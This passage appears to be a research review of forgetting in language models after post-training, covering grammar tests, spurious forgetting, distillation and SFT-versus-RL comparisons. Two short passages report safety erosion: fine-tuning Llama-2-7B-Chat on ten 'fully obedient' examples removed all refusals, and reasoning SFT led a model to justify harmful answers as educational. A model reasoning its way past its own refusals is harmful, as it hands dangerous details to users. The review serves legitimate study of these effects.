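Losses were much more one-sided in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), which compared base models with their post-trained versions in six families of open models. The test has 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages, and the sentences in each pair differ by one inflection, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so it doesn't have to answer a question or follow a format.

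In Gemma 4 31B, Google's largest model in the study, 14.5% of the pairs went from right to wrong after post-training and 2.9% went from wrong to right, a ratio of 5 to 1. Losses outnumbered gains in all six families. The smallest ratio was 1.4 to 1, in Qwen 3.5.

Losses were largest in rare languages. Gemma 4 lost 8.0% of the pairs it had previously got right in the seven languages with the most web text, but 25.4% in the 36 with the least. One reason is that the base model was less confident in those languages, and the pairs Gemma lost were typically ones where it had only mildly preferred the correct sentence. But even among pairs on which the base model was equally confident, the odds of a loss were still 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the rarest languages than in the most common ones, depending on the model family. Losses were also larger for uncommon grammatical forms. Gemma lost 37.4% of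 the pairs that test the dual, a form for exactly two things, compared with 11.7% of those that test the third person.

Some of this loss may come from the way Chen and Jumelet ran the test. They gave base models plain sentences but put the same sentences inside a chat template for post-trained models, where a sentence with no request is unusual. When they asked the models directly which sentence was correct, Gemma 4's average across languages fell only from 84.4% to 82.3% after post-training, compared with a fall from 85.6% to 76.1% on the probability test, and Gemma 3 27B improved slightly. The 5-to-1 ratio therefore applies to one way of testing one part of grammar and is not a general estimate of how much models lose in post-training.

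The study is still compatible with the milder results from Harmon and colleagues. Exam questions test skills that post-training teaches, such as following instructions, reasoning before answering and giving the answer in the expected form, so gains from better elicitation offset losses elsewhere. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences requires none of these skills, so post-training produces few gains to offset the losses. Developers also take most of their post-training data from widely used languages, so rare ones have little protection against forgetting.

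The same lopsided pattern appears in Harmon's data. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model lost 15.2% of the Culture questions and gained 3.0%, again a ratio of about 5 to 1, although its gains exceeded its losses overall. A model can improve overall on a broad set of exams and still lose a lot in areas that its new training neglects. The test format also matters, since Joshi and colleagues, discussed later, found larger falls on free-form tests than on multiple-choice ones.

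### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't show

A wrong answer after training can mean that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, or that the usual prompt no longer brings it out. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between the two cases.

Harmon and colleagues found clear cases where bad formatting looked like forgetting. Qwen2.5-Coder models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested without examples in the prompt, but they had often put their answers inside code, where they were hard to find. Adding examples removed much of the apparent loss. Some models trained to reason about code didn't answer with a letter when the options were numbers. The researchers then had another language model read the responses and pick out the answers. This made the most extreme results milder but didn't change the overall trends, so bad formatting explains only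 some of the losses.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a more general explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). A model has to infer its task from the prompt, and they suggest that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the new tasks rather than erasing the old abilities. If so, a prompt that makes the old task clearer should restore performance without changing the weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as evidence that a different prompt can bring back lost abilities.

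Better results from a new prompt don't always mean that it has undone forgetting, though. Chen and Jumelet placed a short statement in the language being tested before each sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German". Among the largest models in each family, this raised the post-trained models' average score from 78.3% to 80.6%, with the greatest gains in rare languages. Chen and Jumelet conclude that the prompt revealed hidden knowledge. But it also raised the base models' average, from 81.9% to 84.0%, so the gap between base and post-trained models hardly changed, from 3.5 points to 3.4. The prompt brought out knowledge in both kinds of model, but on average it didn't reverse the loss from post-training.

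### Bringing old answers back by retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge by retraining models briefly. They first trained the instruct model Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. This lowered its safety score, the share of harmful requests it refused, from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the score returned to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to rebuild all of the original safety training, but refusing is a simple behavior, and the model might have learned it afresh.

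Zheng and colleagues ruled out fresh learning in a second experiment. They pretrained a new model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the old facts were still there, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the copies the test answers. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the 150-step collapse, and to 96% for a copy taken at the end of training on the new people. Nearly all the facts had survived, even though the model got most of the questions wrong before this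 retraining.

Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model loses access to knowledge it still has. The loss is real for users until someone repairs it, but a developer can restore access with a small sample of old tasks. If the facts had been erased, the developer would have to teach each one again.

### How training can hide many facts at once

Palit and colleagues explain how so many facts can vanish and return together. In their simplified model, the network looks up each fact with an internal pattern called a key. All keys have a component in common, whose strength is α, plus a part specific to the fact. The key produces a hidden state h, from which the network reads the answer. Early in training on new facts, the hidden state of an old fact changes approximately as

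$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. It is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. If the new facts have answers that the old ones never use, this shift favors the new answers everywhere. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers drown them out.

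Training can later undo the shift. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, pushing everything toward the same group of answers no longer helps and starts to obscure the differences between them. In networks that rescale their hidden states to a fixed size, as language models do, training then reverses the shift and many old facts reappear. But smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up, and these don't reverse, so they slowly erode the old knowledge.

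Palit and colleagues tested this on the base model OLMo 2 1B, using facts it already recalled correctly. They trained it on new facts about either invented people or real products. Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases. Recall recovered during further training on the invented people, although the old facts never appeared in the data, but it never recovered with the products.

They then removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the missing old facts after both kinds of training, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the lasting drop in the product experiment therefore came from knowledge that was hidden, not erased. A slower loss remained after the edit, which fits gradual erosion. This is good evidence that both hiding and erosion occur in a real language model, but it comes from one small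 model learning facts, so it is weaker evidence about skills such as reasoning or translation.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence here for damage beyond a change of task or format. The paper defines a "hallucination" as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning, so it is a form of forgetting. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, apparently the base model.

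They first asked the model each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt, and sorted facts by how reliably it answered. They then ran SFT on 8,000 facts it always got right and 8,000 it never did, and tested it on a separate set of well-known facts kept out of training. Accuracy on this held-out set peaked at 93% as the model picked up the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained on known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, ending at about 85% with new facts in the data and 95–97% without them.

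A change in the expected task can't easily explain this. Half of the training questions were about facts the model already knew, in the same format as the test, and it kept answering those almost perfectly. In effect, training applied Zheng's method of restoring access throughout, but accuracy on the held-out facts still fell.

However, training on known facts did hurt recall of weakly held ones, which the model had never answered correctly as its first choice during the initial sorting. Its accuracy on these fell from about 15–17% to 4–5% when it trained only on well-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy questions makes weakly held facts harder to recall. If so, the model lost access to these facts without learning anything new.

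Kaplan and colleagues traced the damage to similarity between new and old names. They taught the model which countries invented places belonged to, where some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by up to 39 points for realistic names, but by no more than 4 for codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither the number of facts learned nor the habit of answering unfamiliar questions can explain the difference.

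Their explanation also treats the model as a memory with a key for each subject. Learning that a new place is in country a changes the score of country y for an old place by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\;k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, k is the key for each place, u is the output direction for each country, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two directions are similar. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Learning a country for a random code barely affects the answer for Milan, because the code's representation has little in common with Milan's. The model keeps its old answer if that answer's lead over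 the alternatives is larger than the accumulated pushes. This would also explain why the least certain answers are often lost first, as in Chen and Jumelet's grammar test.

Kaplan and colleagues found the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training and 79.5% at the end, with a peak of 86.9% across their training runs. Comparing only the scores before and after training shows a loss of 2.6 points and misses most of the decline, because better elicitation had raised the score first.

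Kaplan and colleagues say that some of the damage may be to recall, with the knowledge still in the weights, so even this research doesn't prove that the old facts were gone. Palit and colleagues took their real products from the same collection of questions, and most of the facts that disappeared in Palit and colleagues' experiment were recoverable. However, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting, so some loss must be real.

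### Tests that could tell the difference

The easiest way to test whether a trained model has lost knowledge is to change the prompt. If the model answers correctly with a clearer instruction or a few examples, it still has the knowledge. If it still fails, that is much weaker evidence of loss, because another prompt might work. The starting model needs to be tested with the same prompts, because a prompt that improves both models' answers can look like it recovers lost knowledge, as in the grammar study.

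Zheng's retraining test can reveal knowledge that prompting doesn't. It works best when the facts are independent, so that retraining on some can't teach the model the others. A developer could also compare how quickly a model relearns old facts with how quickly it learns similar new ones. Faster relearning would suggest that some of the knowledge remained, even if the model couldn't answer at first.

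Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's hidden states. But a probe can find information that the model can't use, and a powerful one can learn the answers from its own training data. Palit's edit avoids the second problem because it adds no new facts. The random-direction control shows that the recovery isn't just a result of disturbing the weights.

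Harmon and colleagues report no retraining tests, so how much of the loss in released models is permanent remains unknown. A researcher could use their published question-by-question records to find questions that consistently went from right to wrong, retrain the model on half of them and test it on the rest. Because exam questions overlap in content, retraining on some could teach the model to answer others, so the experiment would need to repeat this with questions that neither the starting model nor the trained one ever got right. If retraining helped much more with the forgotten questions, the trained model must have kept some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

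## Does training on another model's outputs erode what a model knew?

Training on another model's outputs can teach a base model to reason at length within a few hundred updates, but in many experiments it also made models worse at tasks outside the data, such as coding or following instructions about format. Some of those losses came from stopping the training too soon, or from models giving answers in a form that the test didn't recognize, but others have remained after closer checks.

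### How researchers make distilled reasoning data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, built their training data in a typical way. They took 20,480 mathematics problems from a public collection and had Qwen3-32B write several responses to each. They used a program to compare the final answers with the known solutions, and kept one correct response per problem. Each response contains exploratory reasoning, including checks and false starts, followed by a tidy solution, and can be up to 16,384 tokens long. Because the program checked only the final answers, the reasoning may still contain mistakes.

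Such data are off-policy. According to *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), most earlier research on distillation used off-policy data too.

Distillation is popular because it is quick. SFT gives the student a target for every token, while RL gives a single score for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Using the dataset above, Ren and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B-Base's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 66.0% in 640 updates.

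### Reasoning models that got worse at other things

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, in which Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly released reasoning models on twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks fell into three groups, which were mathematics, other reasoning (coding, science, planning and medical exams), and what the researchers called non-reasoning (following instructions, answering questions about a passage, spotting false statements and judging how long everyday events take).

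To compare models that had gained different amounts in mathematics, they defined a transferability index for each group g:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}, \qquad G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \text{ in } g}\left(\frac{a_b}{s_b}-1\right)$$

Here s_b and a_b are the scores on benchmark b before and after training, and n_g is the number of benchmarks in the group, so G_g is the group's average relative gain. An index of 50 means the group's average relative gain was half the relative gain in mathematics. If a model improved at mathematics, a negative index means it got worse, on average, at the group's tasks.

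Huan and colleagues list indices for 15 models, nine trained with SFT and six with RL. On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models have a negative index, ranging from −3 (a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled) to −166 (s1.1-7B). Five of the six RL models have a positive index, and the sixth has an index of −7.

RL's apparent advantage may partly reflect the models' starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruct models, while all six RL models began as base models. (The paper calls both kinds "base model".) An instruct model already follows instructions and answers questions in the expected way, so its scores on such tests have more room to fall. A base model's scores can rise after almost any training that gets it to answer questions properly. The survey can't separate this effect from that of the training method.

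The choice of SFT data also made a large difference. The 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1 and LIMO started from the same Qwen instruct model, but the index on non-reasoning tests was −37 for s1.1 and −7 for LIMO.

### One base model, trained on mathematics in two ways

Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, which avoids the problem of different starting models. It began from Qwen3-14B-Base, so its RL run is RL from the base model. They sometimes call this model Qwen3-14B, which is also the name of an instruct model.

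All training runs used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, once with long reasoning on and once with it off, and the researchers discarded incorrect ones. They trained each student for one and a half passes over its data, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 answers per problem, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty, and stopped after 140 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

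| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average of four | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| – LiveCodeBench, coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Non-reasoning, average of four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| – IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
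| – MC-TACO, everyday time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| – CoQA, questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| – HaluEval, spotting falsehoods | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

(Two of the averages for other reasoning differ from the printed ones, which don't match the individual scores.)

RL did better than SFT on all three averages. SFT with long reasoning nearly doubled the mathematics average and cut the non-reasoning average by more than half. However, the scores on two of the four non-reasoning tests are poor evidence of lost knowledge. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% must mean that the model rarely gave an answer the scoring program could recognize. Even the base model's 35.7% is below chance. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on similar data for one pass, its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 76.0%.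 The CoQA scores look doubtful for the same reason, since a base model of this size should be able to answer more than a tenth of the questions about a passage it is given.

The drop on IFEval is more credible because other researchers have reproduced it. IFEval gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets.

The transferability index is confusing in this experiment. On the non-reasoning tests, SFT without long reasoning has an index of −250 and SFT with long reasoning has −41, even though the model without it lost less. Its index is much worse because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for that model. On other reasoning, the printed indices are 69 for SFT with long reasoning and 80 for RL, but the scores in the paper give about 86 and 84. Nearly all of the gain behind these figures comes from a single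 planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and both trained models scored above 65%. Without that test, SFT's average relative gain on other reasoning falls to about zero and RL's to 26%. The plain scores therefore support the claim that RL transfers better, which the index obscures.

### Drift in hidden states and in word choice

To explain the difference, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training changed the model internally. They recorded the hidden states at every layer before and after training, kept the two directions in which these varied most, and calculated how far the average position had moved. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT with long reasoning. On the non-reasoning tests, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2. SFT without long reasoning moved the model three times as far,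 by 113.7, but that model kept more of its non-reasoning score. The size of the shift therefore poorly predicted how much a model lost in this experiment.

The RL and SFT models differed more clearly in their output probabilities. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT without long reasoning. The paper's description of the method doesn't give the direction of the divergence.

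They also had each trained model write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. On average, a token's rank differed between the trained model and the base model by about one place after RL and by 10.6 places after SFT without long reasoning. In one example, the models were asked to write an email telling a boss that the sender was resigning. The RL model's answer had 14 tokens whose rank had changed, while the answer from the model trained on long reasoning had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several repetitions of "Wait".

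The SFT model had learned to deliberate at length about everything, even an email that needed none. This habit can lower scores without removing any knowledge. The one-sentence refusals in Huang and colleagues' safety data may have had a similar effect by teaching a reasoning model to stop thinking. The token counts exaggerate the contrast, though, because a longer deliberation contains more tokens that can differ.

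### Scores that fall and then recover

Ren and colleagues suspected that short training had made SFT look worse than it is. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, as Huan's group had, and first trained it for one pass over their 20,480 examples. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question, rose from 61.8% to 69.3%, but the IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

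Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ made the results worse, with MMLU-Pro at 58.6% and IFEval at 40.5% after one pass. If the damage from SFT came simply from moving the weights too far, smaller steps should have reduced it.

Then they trained for eight passes, or 640 updates, and tested the model along the way. The table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds.

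| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates | 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA, science | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
| Average tokens per MMLU-Pro answer | 900 | 27,300 | 6,500 | 4,100 |

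The model's MMLU-Pro score fell 21 points in the first 20 updates but ended 12 points above where it started. All the training examples were mathematics problems, which can hardly have retaught the model law or history, so most of the knowledge that seemed lost must still have been in the weights, as it was in Zheng and colleagues' experiments with fictional people.

The last row suggests that the model did badly because many of its answers were cut off. After 20 updates, its average answer was 27,300 tokens long, close to the test's limit of 32,768. The model had picked up the teacher's habit of reasoning at length before it learned how to reach a conclusion. A run on distilled coding data showed the same pattern in coding itself. The coding score fell from 37.5% to 16.2% after 40 updates, when answers averaged 29,300 tokens, then rose to 66.9% by the end of training.

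Repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. In two runs of 640 updates with the same batch size, eight passes over 2,560 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over all 20,480 gave 46.8%. But sixteen passes at double the learning rate, with no decay, lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics.

Stopping early doesn't fully explain the large losses Huan's group found. Their SFT runs lasted about 138 updates. After 160 updates, Ren and colleagues' model had already reached 61.7% on IFEval, compared with 42.3% for Huan's, and 48.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 21.9%. The two groups used different problems, batch sizes and test settings. For IFEval, Ren's group removed the model's reasoning before checking whether the answer followed the instructions, which may matter a lot for a model that reasons before every answer.

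A model whose score rises may also have forgotten some facts. Base models tend to gain on these tests as they learn to answer properly, and those gains can hide lost facts, as Kaplan and colleagues found with Alpaca. Ren and colleagues studied what SFT adds to a base model and did not count how many questions went from right to wrong.

### Losses that longer training did not repair

Recovery depended on the model. The smallest Qwen3 model that Ren and colleagues trained, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, gained 12 points on MMLU-Pro after eight passes but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding, and fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA. Its GPQA answers still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end. On one problem, it repeated the same check dozens of times until it hit the length limit. The researchers conclude that weak models copy the look of careful reasoning without learning to reason.

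Instruction following didn't always recover in larger models either. Over the full training, IFEval scores fell from 51.1% to 46.9% for InternLM2.5-20B-Base and from 55.2% to 42.3% for Granite-4.1-8B-Base, even as Granite's MMLU-Pro score more than doubled. Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base both ended above their starting levels. When the long reasoning was removed from the training examples, leaving only the final solutions, InternLM's IFEval score rose to 52.6%, but its mathematics improved much less.

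The most serious lasting loss was in safety. Qwen3-14B-Base already refused many dangerous requests, and a judge model rated 20.0% of its responses as fully harmful. That figure rose to 53.7% after eight passes of training on mathematics with long reasoning, but only to 23.3% when the same problems and solutions were used without the long reasoning. The model trained on long reasoning often began with a warning, then justified helping by saying the purpose was educational, and then gave the harmful details. A simple keyword detector found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3% before the training.

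The two datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematics can't account for the difference. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learns to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own reluctance. Huang and colleagues found a similar rise in harmful answers in s1.1-32B.

### Whose answers the student learns from

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied which model wrote the training answers and kept the problems almost the same. In their main experiments, they trained a copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics. They then ran SFT on the original base model, using correct answers written either by Qwen3-14B or by the RL-trained copy. Each dataset had about 15,000 problems with one answer each.

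Both SFT models did about as well as the RL model in mathematics. On twelve tests of other reasoning, RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, and both SFT models did worse than that. But the answers from the RL copy, which is a close relative of the student, worked better than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The table shows the results on five of the twelve tests:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | SFT on the RL copy's answers | RL |
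|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench, planning | 23.3 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| BBH, mixed hard tasks | 10.9 | 42.1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exams | 40.1 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| GroundCocoa, reasoning with conditions | 34.7 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 9.2 | 1.1 | 19.4 | 45.7 |

SFT on the stronger model's answers lowered three of these five scores, while SFT on the relative's answers lowered none. This is good evidence that the source of the data matters, because the training method and nearly all of the problems were the same, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model lost knowledge. Guessing on MMLU-Pro would score about 10%, so a score of 1.1% again means that the model failed to answer in the expected form. In Ren's tests, the same base model scored 34.8% on MMLU-Pro before any training.

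A 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the transfer of gains mainly to training on the model's own output, whether through RL or supervised learning, while the 2025 version mostly credited RL. According to the newer version, supervised training does little harm when the model wrote the answers itself, and the problems come from training on text it didn't write (off-policy text). This matters for comparisons like the one by Chen and colleagues, whose SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

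Training on another model's outputs doesn't by itself cause harm, though. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on only the final solutions in Ren's data, all written by another model, without that model's long reasoning, raised its score on IFEval from 64.2% to 71.7% and on MMLU-Pro from 61.8% to 69.1%. By contrast, Huan's SFT run without long reasoning lowered IFEval to 41.4% in fewer than a quarter as many updates.

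Text written by people did more damage than text written by the teacher. Ren and colleagues paired the same problems with human solutions, many of them terse or missing steps. After eight passes, Qwen3-14B-Base had fallen from 37.5% to 20.4% in coding and from 64.2% to 52.8% on IFEval, and it also got slightly worse at mathematics. They blame the poor quality of the solutions. The human solutions were probably also less like what the model would have written itself, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

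The most familiar text wasn't always the best, either. When Hou and colleagues mixed their two sources, 70% from the RL copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B gave the highest average on other reasoning tasks. The exact proportion is not very reliable, since individual scores varied erratically. The C-Eval score, for instance, was 47.8 with 70% from the RL copy, 28.2 with 50% and 52.9 with 30%.

### How much does narrow data matter?

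There is little evidence that training on mathematics alone harms a model's other abilities. Ren and colleagues used an extremely narrow dataset of a teacher model's reasoning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 37.5% to 43.8% in coding and from 61.8% to 65.4% on MMLU-Pro, and lost only 3 points on IFEval. The weaker InternLM model lost 11.5 points on IFEval and gained almost nothing in mathematics.

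Broader data also failed to prevent losses. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on 232,000 distilled examples that included chemistry and business as well as mathematics. Its transferability index on the non-reasoning tests was −57, compared with +39 for a model trained with RL from the same base on the original version of that dataset.

Narrow training limits what a model gains, including with RL. Hu et al. (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, fine-tuned models with RL on one domain at a time and found that the gains carried over inconsistently to other domains and could vanish in those that require a different pattern of reasoning.

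A dataset can also be narrow in the solution methods it shows. SFT usually shows the student one answer per problem, but in Hou and colleagues' RL run the model wrote eight, so they enlarged the SFT data to match. With as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on other reasoning tasks. When they added about 98,000 incorrect answers, SFT matched RL, perhaps because a wrong answer still contains many sound steps. SFT on a dataset of the same size, with 90% of its answers from the RL copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, did better than RL. This method still requires RL, because someone has to train the RL copy before it can write the data.

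Their explanation is that larger datasets include more of the rare methods. They support it with a simplified one-layer network in which each question has K correct answers and each answer depends on a different clue in the question. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the network learns to give each one a probability of about 1/K, while SFT teaches it to match the frequencies in its data. After SFT, the network does well on new questions that need an answer that made up at least 1/log K of the examples, but it is right at most half the time when the needed answer made up 1/K or less. RL only has to bring the answers out because the proof assumes that pretraining has already linked every clue to its answer, which pretraining on real text does not guarantee.

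Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO, with the same base model, problems and number of updates as their SFT run. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, and results on instruction following were mixed. On MMLU-Pro, SFT scored 74.4%, compared with 70.9% for the better of two GRPO runs. But their best GRPO run reached only 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan's reached 55.7% from the same base model in fewer steps, so Ren's GRPO results probably don't show the best RL can do.

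These experiments suggest that stopping training too early caused most of the sudden collapse on knowledge and coding tests, at least in capable base models, because scores recovered with further training even though the data wasn't relevant to those tests. The source of the data probably explains most of the remaining losses. Hou's comparison suggests that who or what wrote the answers matters, while Ren's links the losses to the teacher's long reasoning, which weakened refusals and, in some models, instruction following. Training on a narrow subject mainly limited improvement in other areas. However, all three controlled studies started from base models, so they provide little evidence of how much an instruct model, whose behavior is already more refined, would lose from the same data.

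## Does reinforcement learning forget less in controlled comparisons?

Three research groups compared SFT and RL by training instruct models on the same tasks with each method. In all three comparisons, SFT damaged the models' other abilities far more than RL did. Shenfeld and colleagues searched many settings for the best results each method could reach. Chen and colleagues trained four language models on three tasks. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a vision-language model on seven tasks in a row.

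### The best trade-off each method can reach

With any method, a model will forget less if it is trained less, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run is weak evidence about which method causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained many models with each method, plotted accuracy on the new task against average accuracy on old ones, and found the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one axis without losing on the other. Suppose three SFT runs score 60, 70 and 65 on the new task and, in the same order, 65, 60 and 58 on the old ones. The first two are on the frontier because each beats the other on one axis, but the third isn't because the second beats it on both. If one method's frontier lies above the other's, its models keep more old ability at the same level of new skill.

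The language experiments started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, and the new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept one correct answer per question. For RL, they used a variant of GRPO with 64 answers per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They tested old skills on six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense (two tests), truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

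RL improved the new skill while scores on earlier tasks barely changed, whereas SFT improved it only with a loss of earlier abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep drop in those scores. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier abilities when accuracy on the new task was modest, but lost them quickly as it rose.

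The search favored SFT in one way, since the published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for RL. But it didn't test SFT learning rates below 1 × 10⁻⁵, the peak rate in OLMo 2's SFT, and later studies have challenged the result for this reason. The published curves are smoothed fits to the best runs (those within two points of the frontier), so a developer who tries only one setting could do much worse with either method.

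The robot experiment used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The new task was picking up a can in a simulator, and the old skill was opening and closing drawers. SFT trained OpenVLA to copy another robot model's (RT-1's) successful attempts from a grid of 100 starting positions, while RL trained it on its own attempts from the same positions. OpenVLA again kept more of the old skill after RL than after SFT.

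Larger models also faced the trade-off under SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment with the 7- and 14-billion-weight Qwen instruct models. These started with better general scores, but the scores still fell a lot by the time the models reached high accuracy on the chemistry task. The researchers ran only SFT at these sizes, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL's advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

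### Gains and losses in Llama and Qwen

Chen and colleagues report the size of the losses directly. They trained Llama and Qwen instruct models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown, using 10,000 to 13,000 training examples for each task. They tested old skills on the two tasks not being trained, a mathematics test and two safety tests. SFT used the filtered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers described earlier. GRPO sampled five answers per prompt, with a small penalty on the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model. Training lasted two passes over the data.

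In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task and the drop is the average fall on the other tests, both in percentage points. A negative drop means the other scores rose slightly.

| Starting model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
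| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL did not protect old skills simply by learning less. On Countdown, it gained more than twice as much as SFT with both models and lost nothing on average. SFT did learn more on instruction following, and a developer who cared mainly about that task might reasonably accept Qwen's modest 5.6-point drop on other tasks for 7 more points of gain than with RL. Few developers would probably want the Llama model that improved by 11 points on MMLU but fell by 38 on everything else.

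The Llama model lost more than the Qwen model on all three tasks, even though the teacher was also a Llama. If text from a related model were enough to prevent forgetting, the Llama model should have lost less. However, the two students differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

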